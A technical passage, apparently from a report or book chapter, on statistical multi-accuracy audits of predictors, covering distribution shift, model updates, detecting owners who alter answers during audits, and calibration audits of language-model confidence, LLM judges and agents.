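6. Add tests for the decision. The nurses act at 20%, so the auditor tests each of the 243 groups, and the whole population, three times: for everyone, for patients above the cut-off and for the rest.
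7. Spend what is left of the 1,000 tests on errors that the list may have missed.

| Tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Groups of up to three attributes and the whole population, three tests each | 732 |
| Patterns that decision trees found in the 20,000 search cases | 20 |
| Difference from a rival model, overall and in the 13 basic groups | 14 |
| Nurses' own forecasts at discharge, overall and in the 13 basic groups | 14 |
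| Submissions from outside and tests held back by the auditor | 220 |

All submissions must arrive before the auditor opens the 60,000 test cases. Running the tests then takes about 60 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. A pass covers every listed intersection but not every decision tree, because the auditor tests only the 20 patterns that the search produced.

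Ethnicity needs separate treatment. If a group makes up 10% of patients and a proxy for ethnicity misclassifies 4% of all patients, an audit using the proxy could miss a mean error of 0.40 within the group. The hospital should instead ask a random sample of patients for their ethnicity. About 15,000 answers would include the 1,500 group members the auditor needs, but the result could still be biased if some kinds of patient are less likely to reply.

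Some groups on the list will be too small for a firm conclusion. If only 300 patients over 80 live alone and speak little English, the margin for their mean error is about 0.12. The auditor should report that margin, mark the group as undecided, and ask the hospital for older records of similar patients. Dropping the group from the list would leave out the people the patients' organisations were worried about.

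## Does a passed audit hold for the deployed system?

An audit result applies to one version of a system and one population of cases. Afterwards, the applicants and the economy change, and the developer releases updates. Some owners may also give auditors different answers from the ones users get. This section starts with changes that aren't meant to deceive auditors, because the mathematics of multi-accuracy covers some of them.

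### A different mix of cases

Let w(x) be the number of times more common a case like x is in the new population than in the audited one. If rural borrowers rise from 50% to 60% of all borrowers, w is 1.2 for rural borrowers and 0.8 for urban ones. As long as people with the same x still have the same outcome rate, the value of the test c in the new population is

E[w(x)c(x)(f(x) − y)],

where E is still the average over the old population. This is a multi-accuracy test with w(x)c(x) as the test function. If W is the largest weight, w(x)c(x)/W lies between −1 and 1. If the audited class contains this function, the predictor passes the test for c in the new population at tolerance Wα.

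The lender's model, which predicts 20% for everyone, passed the tests for men, women, urban borrowers and rural borrowers. If the rural share rises to 60% and the sexes stay balanced, the model is still right on average overall, because w is a weighted sum of the urban and rural indicators, which the auditor tested. But the mean error among men rises from zero to 0.02, because the model overestimates the risk of rural men, who now outnumber urban men by three to two. To anticipate this, the auditor would have had to test w times the indicator of men, which depends on both sex and location.

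Other shifts affect even the overall average. If urban men grow from 25% to 40% of borrowers and the other three groups shrink to 20% each, the average prediction is two percentage points too low.

Large weights weaken the guarantee even when the class contains the right functions. If one kind of case becomes three times as common, a tolerance of 0.02 becomes 0.06. To guarantee 0.02 after the change, the auditor would have to test to a tolerance of about 0.007, which takes nine times as many cases by Hoeffding's inequality. If the new population includes people unlike any in the old one, such as borrowers from another country, the lender can learn nothing about them from the old audit.

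An auditor who can draw cases from the new population doesn't need to wait for their outcomes. The auditor can estimate w from the case descriptions alone, then reweight the old file and recompute every test. For the growth in urban men, keeping the same margins takes about 12% more cases, if errors are similar in size across groups. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès also extend their method from groups to certain shifts in the population.

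### One predictor for many populations

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, used the reweighting argument to build predictors for estimating the average outcome in new populations from labelled data on a single old one. The usual method is propensity scoring, which estimates how likely a person with given characteristics is to come from the old population rather than the new one, and uses the odds as weights. Researchers have to repeat this for every new population. A predictor is universally adaptable if its average prediction in any new population is nearly as accurate as the propensity estimate.

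The paper proves that a predictor has this property if it is multi-accurate for the weights that propensity scoring could produce. (It calls the condition multicalibration, but a footnote explains that this is the weaker variant.) For any function c in the class, the average prediction in the new population differs from the true outcome rate by at most

α + E|w(x) − c(x)|.

The first term limits the error when c equals the true weight w. Prediction errors are at most 1 in size, so replacing c with w adds no more than the average difference between them. The test functions here are the weights without rescaling, so α already accounts for their size.

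To test this, Kim, Kern and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict death within 15 years from a US health survey of 20,050 adults. They repaired it with ridge regression and applied it to a second survey with a different mix of people. In the first survey 28% of participants died, and in the second 18% did. The table gives the size of the error in the estimated death rate, in percentage points.

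| Group | True rate in second survey | Propensity scoring | Random forest | Repaired forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57% | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 16.48% | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.23% | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.25% | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| Hispanic | 10.18% | 1.73 | 2.91 | 1.55 |

The repair reduced the error in every group that the paper reports except people aged 75 and over, or 11 of the 12. It also beat propensity scoring in 9 of the 12, or in 7 when the researchers fitted separate propensity scores for each group. That is a good result for a predictor built without any data from the second survey, but for the youngest adults, an error of 1.76 points is large compared with a true rate of 2.23%.

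A second experiment used survey data on voting and steadily increased the difference between populations. A predictor repaired with ridge regression kept its overall error low. One repaired with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift, but made considerable errors when a logistic regression had generated it. The class of functions used for the repair therefore has to match the shift. Ye and Li (2026) reach the same conclusion under weaker assumptions in *Multicalibration Boosting*.

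An auditor can prepare for likely shifts when choosing the class. The hospital auditor tested every group defined by up to three attributes, so the audit result still holds, at a looser tolerance, if the age mix changes. This is because any group defined by two other attributes splits by age into groups that the auditor tested.

### When similar people have different outcomes

Reweighting fails when the link between x and y changes. In a recession, default rates might rise by ten percentage points among borrowers whose records look the same as before. A predictor that was exactly right for every borrower is then ten points too low for all of them, and it fails even the test for the constant function.

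The link can also change without any change in the economy if the file omits something relevant. Suppose the lender doesn't record its borrowers' industries, and a new advertising campaign attracts people from a declining one. Their records may look like those of earlier borrowers, but their risk is higher. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) names missing variables, misleading correlations and confounding as common causes of such changes. It extends multicalibration to functions that depend on the outcome as well as on x.

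Such functions can protect against particular changes, but no useful predictor could pass all of them. One such function is the outcome y itself. If every borrower has a 20% risk and the model predicts 0.2, the average of y(f(x) − y) is 0.2 × (0.2 − 1), or −0.16, so the model fails even though it predicts every borrower's risk correctly.

The auditor therefore needs recent outcomes. A basic check of the overall mean error needs about 3,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, that many give the error to within 0.05, which would reveal the ten-point rise in defaults. Repeating all the group tests takes as many cases as the original audit.

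### Model updates

When the developer replaces f with a new version f′, the value of each test changes by

E[c(x)(f′(x) − f(x))].

The auditor can compute how much an update changes each test value by running both versions on the same cases, without knowing the outcomes. If the update moves predictions by 0.01 on average, ignoring direction, no test value can change by more than 0.01, so a predictor that was multi-accurate at 0.02 is still multi-accurate at 0.03. The auditor can also test the new version on the old file, which includes outcomes, provided the developer hasn't trained on that file. Calibration needs a full new check because its tests depend on the predicted values, which the update has changed.

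Retraining on new data could also let a change in one group's data spoil the predictions for another. *Multigroup Robustness* (2024) shows that multi-accuracy limits this. Suppose the developer makes the old and new versions multi-accurate at tolerance ε, each on its own training data, and the mix of cases stays the same. The average prediction for a group can then change by at most 2ε plus the change in that group's average outcome, since each version's average prediction is within ε of the average outcome in its training data.

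But an update can leave every audited value unchanged and still make the predictions worse. Suppose the lender's new version predicts 10% for urban men and rural women, who default at a rate of 30%, and 30% for everyone else, who default at a rate of 10%. The errors still cancel within each of the four tested groups, so all four values stay at zero, but the error for each combination of sex and location has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20.

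The auditor can detect this by using the update as a test function. The difference f′(x) − f(x) is −0.1 for urban men and rural women and +0.1 for the others. Rescaled to −1 and +1, it gives a value of 0.20 on the new version's errors. This adds only one test per update, and the test covers exactly the people whose predictions changed.

### When the owner knows which cases the auditor will check

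All the sample sizes so far assume that the owner chose the predictor before the auditor drew the cases. If the owner can choose it afterwards, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues studied how much an audit can establish when the owner may replace the model afterwards, as long as the new one gives the same answers on the audited cases. Yan and Zhang introduced this framework in 2022. The auditor measures the statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The less this gap can vary among the models that fit the recorded answers, the more robust the audit is.

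Suppose the owner's type of model can fit any pattern of decisions. The recorded answers then reveal nothing about anyone outside the audit. The paper proves that the possible values of the parity gap span a range of

2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 0 audited).

The gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so a range of width 2 means complete uncertainty. After the auditor checks 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8 wide. Its width depends only on how many cases are audited in each group, so no method of choosing cases can narrow it more than random sampling does.

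Real models have limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. The researchers trained linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and ensembles of trees on three datasets, using 500 settings, and simulated audits of 10% of the data. The range widened as this capacity grew and reached almost 2 on two of the datasets. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best were easy to audit. But an auditor can't assume that owners will choose those settings, because the ones that were hardest to audit usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

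Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the parity gap can change after an audit. For example, suppose there are two groups of 5,000 people, and half of each group gets a favourable decision. Even if the auditor picks the 1,000 most informative people, an owner who can use any model could later raise the gap by 0.8. If the auditor picks 3,000 people, the figure is 0.4. The logistic regressions and neural networks in their experiments allowed smaller changes because these models can't fit every pattern.

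These worst cases assume that the owner is completely free to change the model's predictions outside the audited cases. They are a strong reason not to treat agreement on the audited cases as proof that the model hasn't changed, but they don't apply to a model that stays fixed.

### What the auditor knows in advance

An owner can also alter the answers during the audit itself. Auditors may be able to detect this if they know roughly what honest answers look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, analyse this approach and warn that the knowledge must not be public. If the owner knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can choose ones that look both fair and honest.

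In the main version of the method by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the auditor privately collects cases with known correct labels. If the system's answers disagree with these labels more often than a competent model's would, the auditor suspects manipulation. The researchers tested this on photographs of celebrities and on employment data from Minnesota, with audits of 100 to 5,000 cases. In the simulations, an owner could hide parity gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. In one of four settings, where the task was to tell whether a person is smiling, larger audits eventually made hiding a gap impossible. Competent models rarely disagree on that task, so altered answers stand out. In the other three settings, some manipulation remained undetectable even with the largest audits.

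If the auditor keeps the outcomes private, an owner can pass a large multi-accuracy audit only with answers that are accurate on average for the tested groups. Passing then shows at least that the owner can make such predictions, even if users don't receive them. A passed parity audit doesn't show this, because an owner can satisfy parity without knowing anything about the people concerned. The multi-accuracy audit loses this advantage when the owner already knows the outcomes, as a bank does for its own past borrowers.

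### Which updates keep the audited value?

Banning all changes after an audit would stop developers from fixing faults. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a framework that permits changes if they preserve the audited property. The owner discloses the class of models it may switch to, and the auditor gets a random sample of cases with the current system's decisions. In a weak audit, the auditor estimates the property and finds one model in the new class with the same value, up to a small error. In a strong audit, the auditor identifies all such models. The framework follows "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, so the result must be nearly right with high probability.

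For statistical parity, the number of labelled cases in a weak audit grows like D/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. D is a new measure called the SP dimension, which resembles the VC dimension but ignores differences between models that don't affect how they treat the two groups. Straight-line classifiers in a plane can label three points in eight ways, but Ajarra and Basu count only five distinct ways of treating the groups, so D is log₂ 5, or about 2.3, instead of 3. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of labels is enough. The labels are the system's own decisions, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for outcomes.

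The experiments replaced a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests. In each of the four settings shown, at most one in eight candidate replacements kept parity within the tolerance of its original value. An ordinary update is therefore quite likely to change an audited statistic unintentionally. The paper reports that errors in estimating parity stayed below 0.005, but its results table lists errors of 0.023 and 0.008 with 1,000 labels, so the method's precision is uncertain.

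The framework also covers overall prediction error, but not multi-accuracy. For multi-accuracy, the auditor can compare the two versions' predictions on the same cases, if the population stays the same.

### Remedies that need no access to internals

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues showed that internal access can help expose substituted responses. However, an auditor can use all of the following remedies without seeing code, weights or activations.

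| Remedy | What it can reveal | What the owner must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample from real use, with outcomes | Changes in the cases, the outcomes or the model | Logs, unless users supply their records |
| Comparison with answers that users received | Different treatment of auditors and users | Nothing, if users share their scores |
| Unannounced queries | Special behaviour during announced audits | Ordinary access to the service |
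| Hidden selection from committed answers | Answers tailored to the audited cases | Answers for a long list of cases |
| Proof that an answer came from a committed version | A swapped model | Cooperation and extra computation |
| Repeated audits | Changes since the last audit | New data each time |

Samples from real use are the most valuable because they reflect both the current population and the predictions that affect people, but their outcomes can take a long time to observe. A hospital learns within a month whether a patient has returned, while a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

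Comparing the audit answers with the predictions users receive is much faster. If the audit answers pass every test at 0.02, but users' predictions for the same cases have a value above 0.04 on some test, the two sets must differ by more than 0.02 on average. No prediction can differ by more than 1, so more than 2% of the answers must be different. With about 150 random comparisons, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. For a small group, the comparisons should come from that group. If its mean error differs by 0.05 between the two sets, about 60 comparisons give the same chance. Borrowers can supply the scores they received, and the auditor doesn't need their outcomes. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as an update between the dates of the two predictions, so the owner should have a chance to explain it.

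Small manipulations of small audits are harder to detect. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that two altered answers out of 400 can change a parity gap by 0.01. Fifty random comparisons would have only about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the two. An auditor should therefore not pass a model whose result is barely within the tolerance.

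Unannounced queries make it harder for a company to adjust its system to what an auditor checks. According to a 2025 Reuters report that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and removed the advertisements those searches would find, rather than screening all advertisements systematically. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that current regulatory practice requires auditors to give notice. A workable compromise is to announce the main audit but not the comparisons, since the comparisons' 150 queries are far easier to spread over ordinary use than the audit's 53,000.

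#### Committing to answers or to a model

Hoeffding's inequality requires the predictions to be fixed before the sample is drawn, and a commitment restores that order. In the protocol by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, the owner and the auditor agree on a long list of cases. The owner records the system's answer to each and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random subset by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the owner which entries the auditor reads. Retrieval from a one-gigabyte table takes about 0.12 seconds.

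The commitment doesn't prove that the recorded answers match those that users get. To check this, the auditor includes some cases whose deployed answers are known independently. In the paper's calculations, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance that these cases would expose a manipulation. The chance remained very small on a dataset of hateful posts in which the smaller group made up 8% of cases.

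The doubling is less well supported than the protocol. The chance of detection depends on the share of answers that the owner alters. Hiding the audited cases makes the list longer, but by the paper's formulas it raises that share only because the owner wants a safety margin against an unlucky sample. The theorem shows that a certain number of changes is enough to pass with high probability, but it does not show that the owner needs that many. An owner willing to take more risk could alter fewer answers.

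Committing to a whole model version is stronger. The owner publishes a digest of the model file, then shows that a given answer came from that file with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true. If users can request these proofs too, the owner can't swap the model unnoticed. These methods need the owner's active cooperation and can take a lot of computation. Secure hardware can provide similar assurance, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer.

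All of these defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers the case where several auditors pool their results and one of them colludes with the owner. Taking the median instead of the mean limits the influence of a single false report, but such methods work less well when the auditors' data differ for legitimate reasons.

#### Repeating the audit

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that no single audit can rule out harmful changes made afterwards. Repeating the audit requires more data, mainly because each audit needs its own cases and only slightly because each must meet a stricter error limit. An auditor who runs four audits a year can keep the chance of any misleading estimate that year to 5% by allowing 1.25% for each audit. With 1,000 tests and a precision of 0.02, each audit then needs about 60,000 cases instead of 53,000, for a total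 of 240,000 a year.

Few auditors will have that many new outcomes, so it makes sense to run a full audit only when smaller checks show a need for one. Each month, the auditor can estimate the new mix of cases, compare 150 answers and check the overall mean error on the latest outcomes. After each update, the auditor can run the old and new versions on stored cases. If any of these checks shows a change that could push a test value past the tolerance, the old result should lapse until the auditor repeats the full set of tests.

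## Can language models be audited this way?

Multi-accuracy compares numerical predictions with outcomes, but a language model writes text. To apply it, an auditor must first choose a number that the system gives for each case, an outcome to compare it with, and test functions computed from the prompt and the answer. The table shows three ways to do this.

| Number | Outcome | Possible test functions |
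|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence in its answer | 1 if the answer is correct | Topic, language, length of the question |
| A verifier's probability that a reply is unsafe | 1 if reviewers call it unsafe | Type of request, presence of a warning |
| A judge's probability that the first of two answers is better | 1 if a person prefers the first | Length, position and authorship of the answers |

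The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one, which works even for models that outsiders can only query. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had four language models rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models recommended items from a catalogue and sometimes named items that weren't in it. They were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. These errors could cancel out in an audit that pooled the two catalogues, so the test functions should include an indicator for each catalogue.

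Some errors are so large that the constant test function would reveal them. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models were overconfident on average on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and reached 59.6 points for another model.

The number also depends on how the auditor obtains it. Researchers have used the probability a model gives to the words of its answer, a separate statement of confidence, or the agreement among repeated answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that some papers leave out details such as the prompt. An auditor should fix the procedure in advance, because changing the prompt in effect changes the predictor.

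Collecting many answers to one prompt is easy, but they tend to be right or wrong together. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) models this by assuming that all answers to a prompt share one outcome with probability ρ. If ρ is 0.5, ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 1,800 independent answers. The auditor should average the errors for each prompt and count each prompt as one case.

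### Outcomes other than yes or no

Many outcomes for text vary by degree, such as the share of claims in a summary that are false. The multi-accuracy condition stays the same if y is any number between 0 and 1 and f(x) predicts its average. The sample sizes from Hoeffding's inequality also stay the same, because they depend only on the range of the values.

An average can hide an important difference, however. One model might make false claims at a rate of 5% in every summary, while another writes one summary in twenty that is entirely false. To distinguish them, the auditor needs a second statistic, such as the share of summaries in which more than half the claims are false. Gopalan and colleagues define multi-accuracy for a whole list of statistics. Each is the average of a function sᵢ(y) with values between −1 and 1, and the predictor gives an estimate pᵢ(x) of each one. The condition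 is

|E[c(x)(pᵢ(x) − sᵢ(y))]| ≤ α for every c in C and every i.

With 1,000 test functions and a precision of 0.02, testing ten statistics instead of one raises the number of cases needed only from 53,000 to about 64,000.

Quantiles need a slightly different test. Suppose a model outputs a limit q(x) and predicts that a summary's share of false claims, y, will stay within it 90% of the time. The auditor can average c(x)(1[y ≤ q(x)] − 0.9), where 1[y ≤ q(x)] is 1 if the share stayed within the limit and 0 if not. If the limits hold 90% of the time in a group, the average for that group is zero.

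*The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) shows that a property of an outcome permits multicalibration if and only if it is elicitable, meaning that some loss function is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the property's true value. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but the variance on its own is not. If half of all cases always have the outcome 0 and the rest always have 1, the variance is zero in each half but 1/4 overall. An auditor can instead test predictions of the averages of the outcome y and its square y², which together determine the variance.

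### A judge of two answers

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. The judge sees a prompt and two answers and gives a probability f(x) that a person would prefer the first. The outcome y is 1 if a person did prefer it. (Reviewers can be mistaken too, which the next section covers.) Judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers by models from their own family. An auditor can test for each:

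- **Length:** c is +1 if the first answer is longer, −1 if the second is longer and 0 if they are equal.
- **Position:** c is always 1, so a positive value means that the judge overrates whichever answer comes first.
- **Family:** c is +1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's family, −1 if only the second does and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a judge gives these results:

| Comparison | Share of cases | Judge's average probability for the first | People who prefer the first | Mean error |
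|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer longer | 40% | 67% | 55% | +0.12 |
| Second answer longer | 40% | 33% | 45% | −0.12 |
| Same length | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The position test gives zero because the errors in the first two rows cancel. The length test reverses the sign of the second row, so the errors add up to 0.096 and the judge fails at a tolerance of 0.02. People also prefer the longer answer somewhat more often, and the audit doesn't penalize the judge for matching that preference. A judge that ignored length and always answered 50% would fail in the other direction, with a value of −0.04.

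To test whether the error grows with the difference in length, the auditor can let c(x) be the difference in word count divided by the total word count. If the mean error is 0.2 times c(x) and c(x)² averages 0.25, the test's value is 0.05, well above the tolerance. Individual errors have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the correlation between error and length is only about 0.2 and would be hard to see in a plot of single comparisons.

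A test for one bias can also pick up errors caused by another. Suppose exactly one answer comes from the judge's family in 30% of comparisons, and that answer is the longer one in 70% of these and the shorter one in the rest. The family test then gives 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.12, or about 0.014, even if the judge responds only to length. Testing intersections of family and length helps to separate the two explanations. When the family's answer is shorter, this judge underrates it by 0.12, while a judge that favoured only its own family would still overrate it.

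Even intersections don't prove that length causes the error. To show that, the auditor has to change the length of an answer without changing its quality, then query the judge again. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 biases, starting from 500 comparisons for each. They added features such as invented citations, flattery, attractive formatting or a claim that most people prefer one answer. They measured bias only on comparisons that the judge originally got right, to avoid mistaking a lack of knowledge for bias. Many of these features can also serve as test functions on ordinary data.

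The position, family and two length tests together need about 6,500 comparisons with human labels to reach a precision of 0.02, according to Bernstein's inequality with a variance of 0.25.

### Repairing the judge

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that uses Meta's repair algorithm MCGrad to correct such errors. The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight Meta model, which stated its confidence once for each comparison. MCGrad received this number and an embedding of the difference between the two answers, and learned corrections from labelled comparisons. The researchers tested the corrections on prompts not used in training, from five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons.

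The researchers defined the groups by position, length and family. The basic version of MCGrad did not receive these groups, but a second version did. To measure the error in a group, the researchers sorted its comparisons by score, added up the errors in that order and recorded the range of the running total. The table gives this error, in per cent, for the worst group of each kind.

| Dataset | Bias | Raw judge | Repaired | Repaired with named groups |
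|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU, 73,900 comparisons | Position | 12.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| PKU | Length | 22.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Arena, 53,800 comparisons | Position | 16.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Arena | Length | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Arena | Family | 16.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| MT-Bench, 709 comparisons | Position | 15.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| MT-Bench | Family | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The basic version reduced error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family across the datasets. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. The repair had little effect on MT-Bench, where even four simple tests would have a margin of error of about 0.06.

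Not all of this improvement came from removing the three biases. The raw judge's errors on Arena were nearly the same for position, length and family, which suggests it was overconfident in general. Platt scaling, which ignores groups, achieved about three quarters of CaLLM's improvement in log loss on that dataset. CaLLM reduced the errors within groups more than Platt scaling did for every bias on every dataset. Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from the embedding, since MCGrad could use it to learn which answers people like.

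The method doesn't need access to the judge's internals. The main experiments used the embedding from the judge's last hidden layer, but a small public embedding model worked about as well for position and family. It did worse for length, but giving MCGrad the groups explicitly fixed this, cutting the length error on PKU from 7.4% to 2.4%.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used this text to predict whether an answer is correct. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer questions from four benchmarks. In a separate query, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false, and used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the initial score.

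The score was corrected for two kinds of group. The first kind was based on topic, with a clustering algorithm sorting each benchmark's questions into 27 to 42 topics. The second kind was based on a larger model's answers to ten yes-or-no questions about each reasoning text, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or treated several answers as plausible.

Correcting scores by topic alone is not enough, because errors within a topic can cancel out. In computer security, answers with corrected scores between 70% and 80% had a mean score of 76.1% and were right 74.7% of the time. But the model was right only 50.0% of the time when the reasoning treated several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% for the other answers. The mean score was about 76% in both groups.

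The table gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared error, on questions not used for the correction.

| Benchmark | Raw score | Same correction for all groups | Correction by topic | Topic and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

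Most of the improvement came from the correction that ignored groups. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics reduced the remaining error by 4.5% to 15.0%. But it did not make the scores consistently more reliable within topics, and on TriviaQA the calibration error for the worst topic rose from 0.046 to 0.066.

A similar test on unsafe replies gave a smaller gain. The ten questions about reasoning lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five questions about safety lowered it to 0.102, but the error for the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106.

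The corrections can also make predictions worse on unfamiliar questions. Qwen3-8B was right about 21% of PopQA questions and 83% of MMLU questions. When Fedorova and colleagues applied the corrections learned on PopQA to MMLU, the Brier score was 0.269, worse than the 0.233 for the raw score. In the other 11 pairings of benchmarks, the transferred corrections improved on the raw score.

This method needs access to the reasoning text and the probabilities of two words, but not to the model's hidden layers. The reasoning doesn't have to describe how the model reached its answer, as long as its features help predict errors. An outside auditor can't form these groups if the provider hides the reasoning.

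### Confidence across languages

Language is an obvious choice of test function for a model with users around the world. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from eight families on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages, taking the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. On a benchmark with 15 languages, the calibration error of Llama 3 was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. Seven of the eight models were better calibrated in English. The exception, Olmo 3, had errors of 28.7% in English and 27.2% in the other languages. Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, had a small gap, with errors of 12.1% in English and 13.7% in the others.

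Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested. Across the 15 languages, Llama 3's average confidence was 36.0% and its accuracy was 43.2%, so the constant test function would give about −0.07, although the calibration error averaged 22%. Testing each language separately would show where Llama 3's mean error was larger, but only a calibration test would detect errors that cancel within a language.

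Llama 3 answered 43.0% of the Japanese questions correctly but only 23.1% of the Chinese ones, slightly worse than guessing among four options. The Chinese result looks suspicious, and part of the gap for Chinese may reflect how the experiment read the model's answers.

The gap between English and other languages persisted when Llama 3 wrote its own answers and stated its confidence in them, a test that an outside auditor can reproduce. Its calibration error on general questions was 26.9% in English and 41.1% in other languages. On mathematics, the errors were 12.8% and 23.8%, respectively.

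An auditor can find the gap from outputs alone, but the proposed repair requires internal access because it takes confidence from intermediate layers and averages the layers that are best calibrated for each language. This cut Llama 3's calibration error from 22.4% to 6.0%, and a further correction for each language reduced it to 3.1%. Isotonic regression on the ordinary score only reduced the error to 20.2%, but it applied the same correction to every language. The main comparison omits a separate isotonic regression for each language, which would be the most useful alternative for an outsider. Using the intermediate layers does seem to help, because averaging the better ones reduced the error to 11.8% even without information about the language.

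### Text and actions without a probability

Auditing a language model's confidence score does not check the quality of its answers. A model that answers every medical question wrongly and states a confidence of 0% makes no prediction errors, so it passes every test. Repairing the score leaves the answers unchanged unless someone uses it to withhold or flag them. A correctness score also covers only one property of an answer. A correct answer may still reveal private information, so each property needs its own score and its own outcome to compare it with.

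Agents, which carry out tasks by running commands or using websites, usually act without stating any probability, but a developer can train them to state one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent to state, at each step, its chance of eventually completing the task. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent had mainly learned to recognise tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

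An auditor without a developer's help can build a separate predictor of failures and audit that predictor. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) predicts success from features of an agent's whole run. This prediction supplies the number the audit otherwise lacks, which the auditor can compare with whether the run failed. But passing the audit shows only that the predictor is right on average, which is possible whether the agent fails in 1% of runs or 40%, so the auditor should also report the failure rates.

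Labelled runs also take a lot of work to produce, since someone has to run the agent and often a person has to check the result. After an update to the agent, the auditor needs new labelled runs because the old outcomes no longer apply. And like the lie detectors in the access experiments, a predictor trained on known failures may not detect other kinds.

### Failures in one case out of 100,000

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one conversation out of 100,000, and a predictor assigns every conversation a failure probability of zero. The predictor misses every failure, but no test function can produce a value above 0.00001 in magnitude. The predictor therefore passes a multi-accuracy audit at a tolerance of 0.02, regardless of the function class.

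A stricter tolerance requires far more data. The auditor needs about 300,000 randomly sampled conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 3.4 million, by Bernstein's inequality, to estimate a single test to within half the failure rate.

The auditor needs less data if they know where the failures occur. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a failure, and all the failures involve a type of request that makes up 0.1% of conversations. The failure rate for that type is then 1%, so about 300 such conversations give a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

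A failure predictor can help find such conversations. Suppose it flags 90% of failures and 1% of harmless conversations. If ten million conversations include 100 failures, it flags 90 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless conversations. Roughly one flagged conversation in 1,100 is then a failure, so reviewing 3,300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. With random sampling, the same chance requires reviewing 300,000 conversations.

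But the auditor also has to find out how many failures the predictor misses. In this example, ten failures remain among 9.9 million unflagged conversations. The auditor would have to review about three million of those conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

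## What if the true outcome is hidden or mislabelled?

A multi-accuracy audit compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so any fault in the records carries over to the audit. Kim and colleagues define the audit using f(x) − y, the difference between the prediction and whatever outcome was recorded. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume that cases are drawn at random from the whole population and that each recorded outcome is what really happened. In real data, one of these assumptions is often false.

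Suppose that labellers' mistakes shift the average recorded outcome by b(x) for cases like x. The audit then measures

E[c(x)(f(x) − y − b(x))].

Suppose the labellers' bias shifts the recorded rate by b(x). A predictor that outputs the true rate plus b(x) copies that bias and passes every test with a value of zero. A predictor that outputs the true rate gets −E[c(x)b(x)] on the test c, and it fails if the absolute value exceeds the tolerance.

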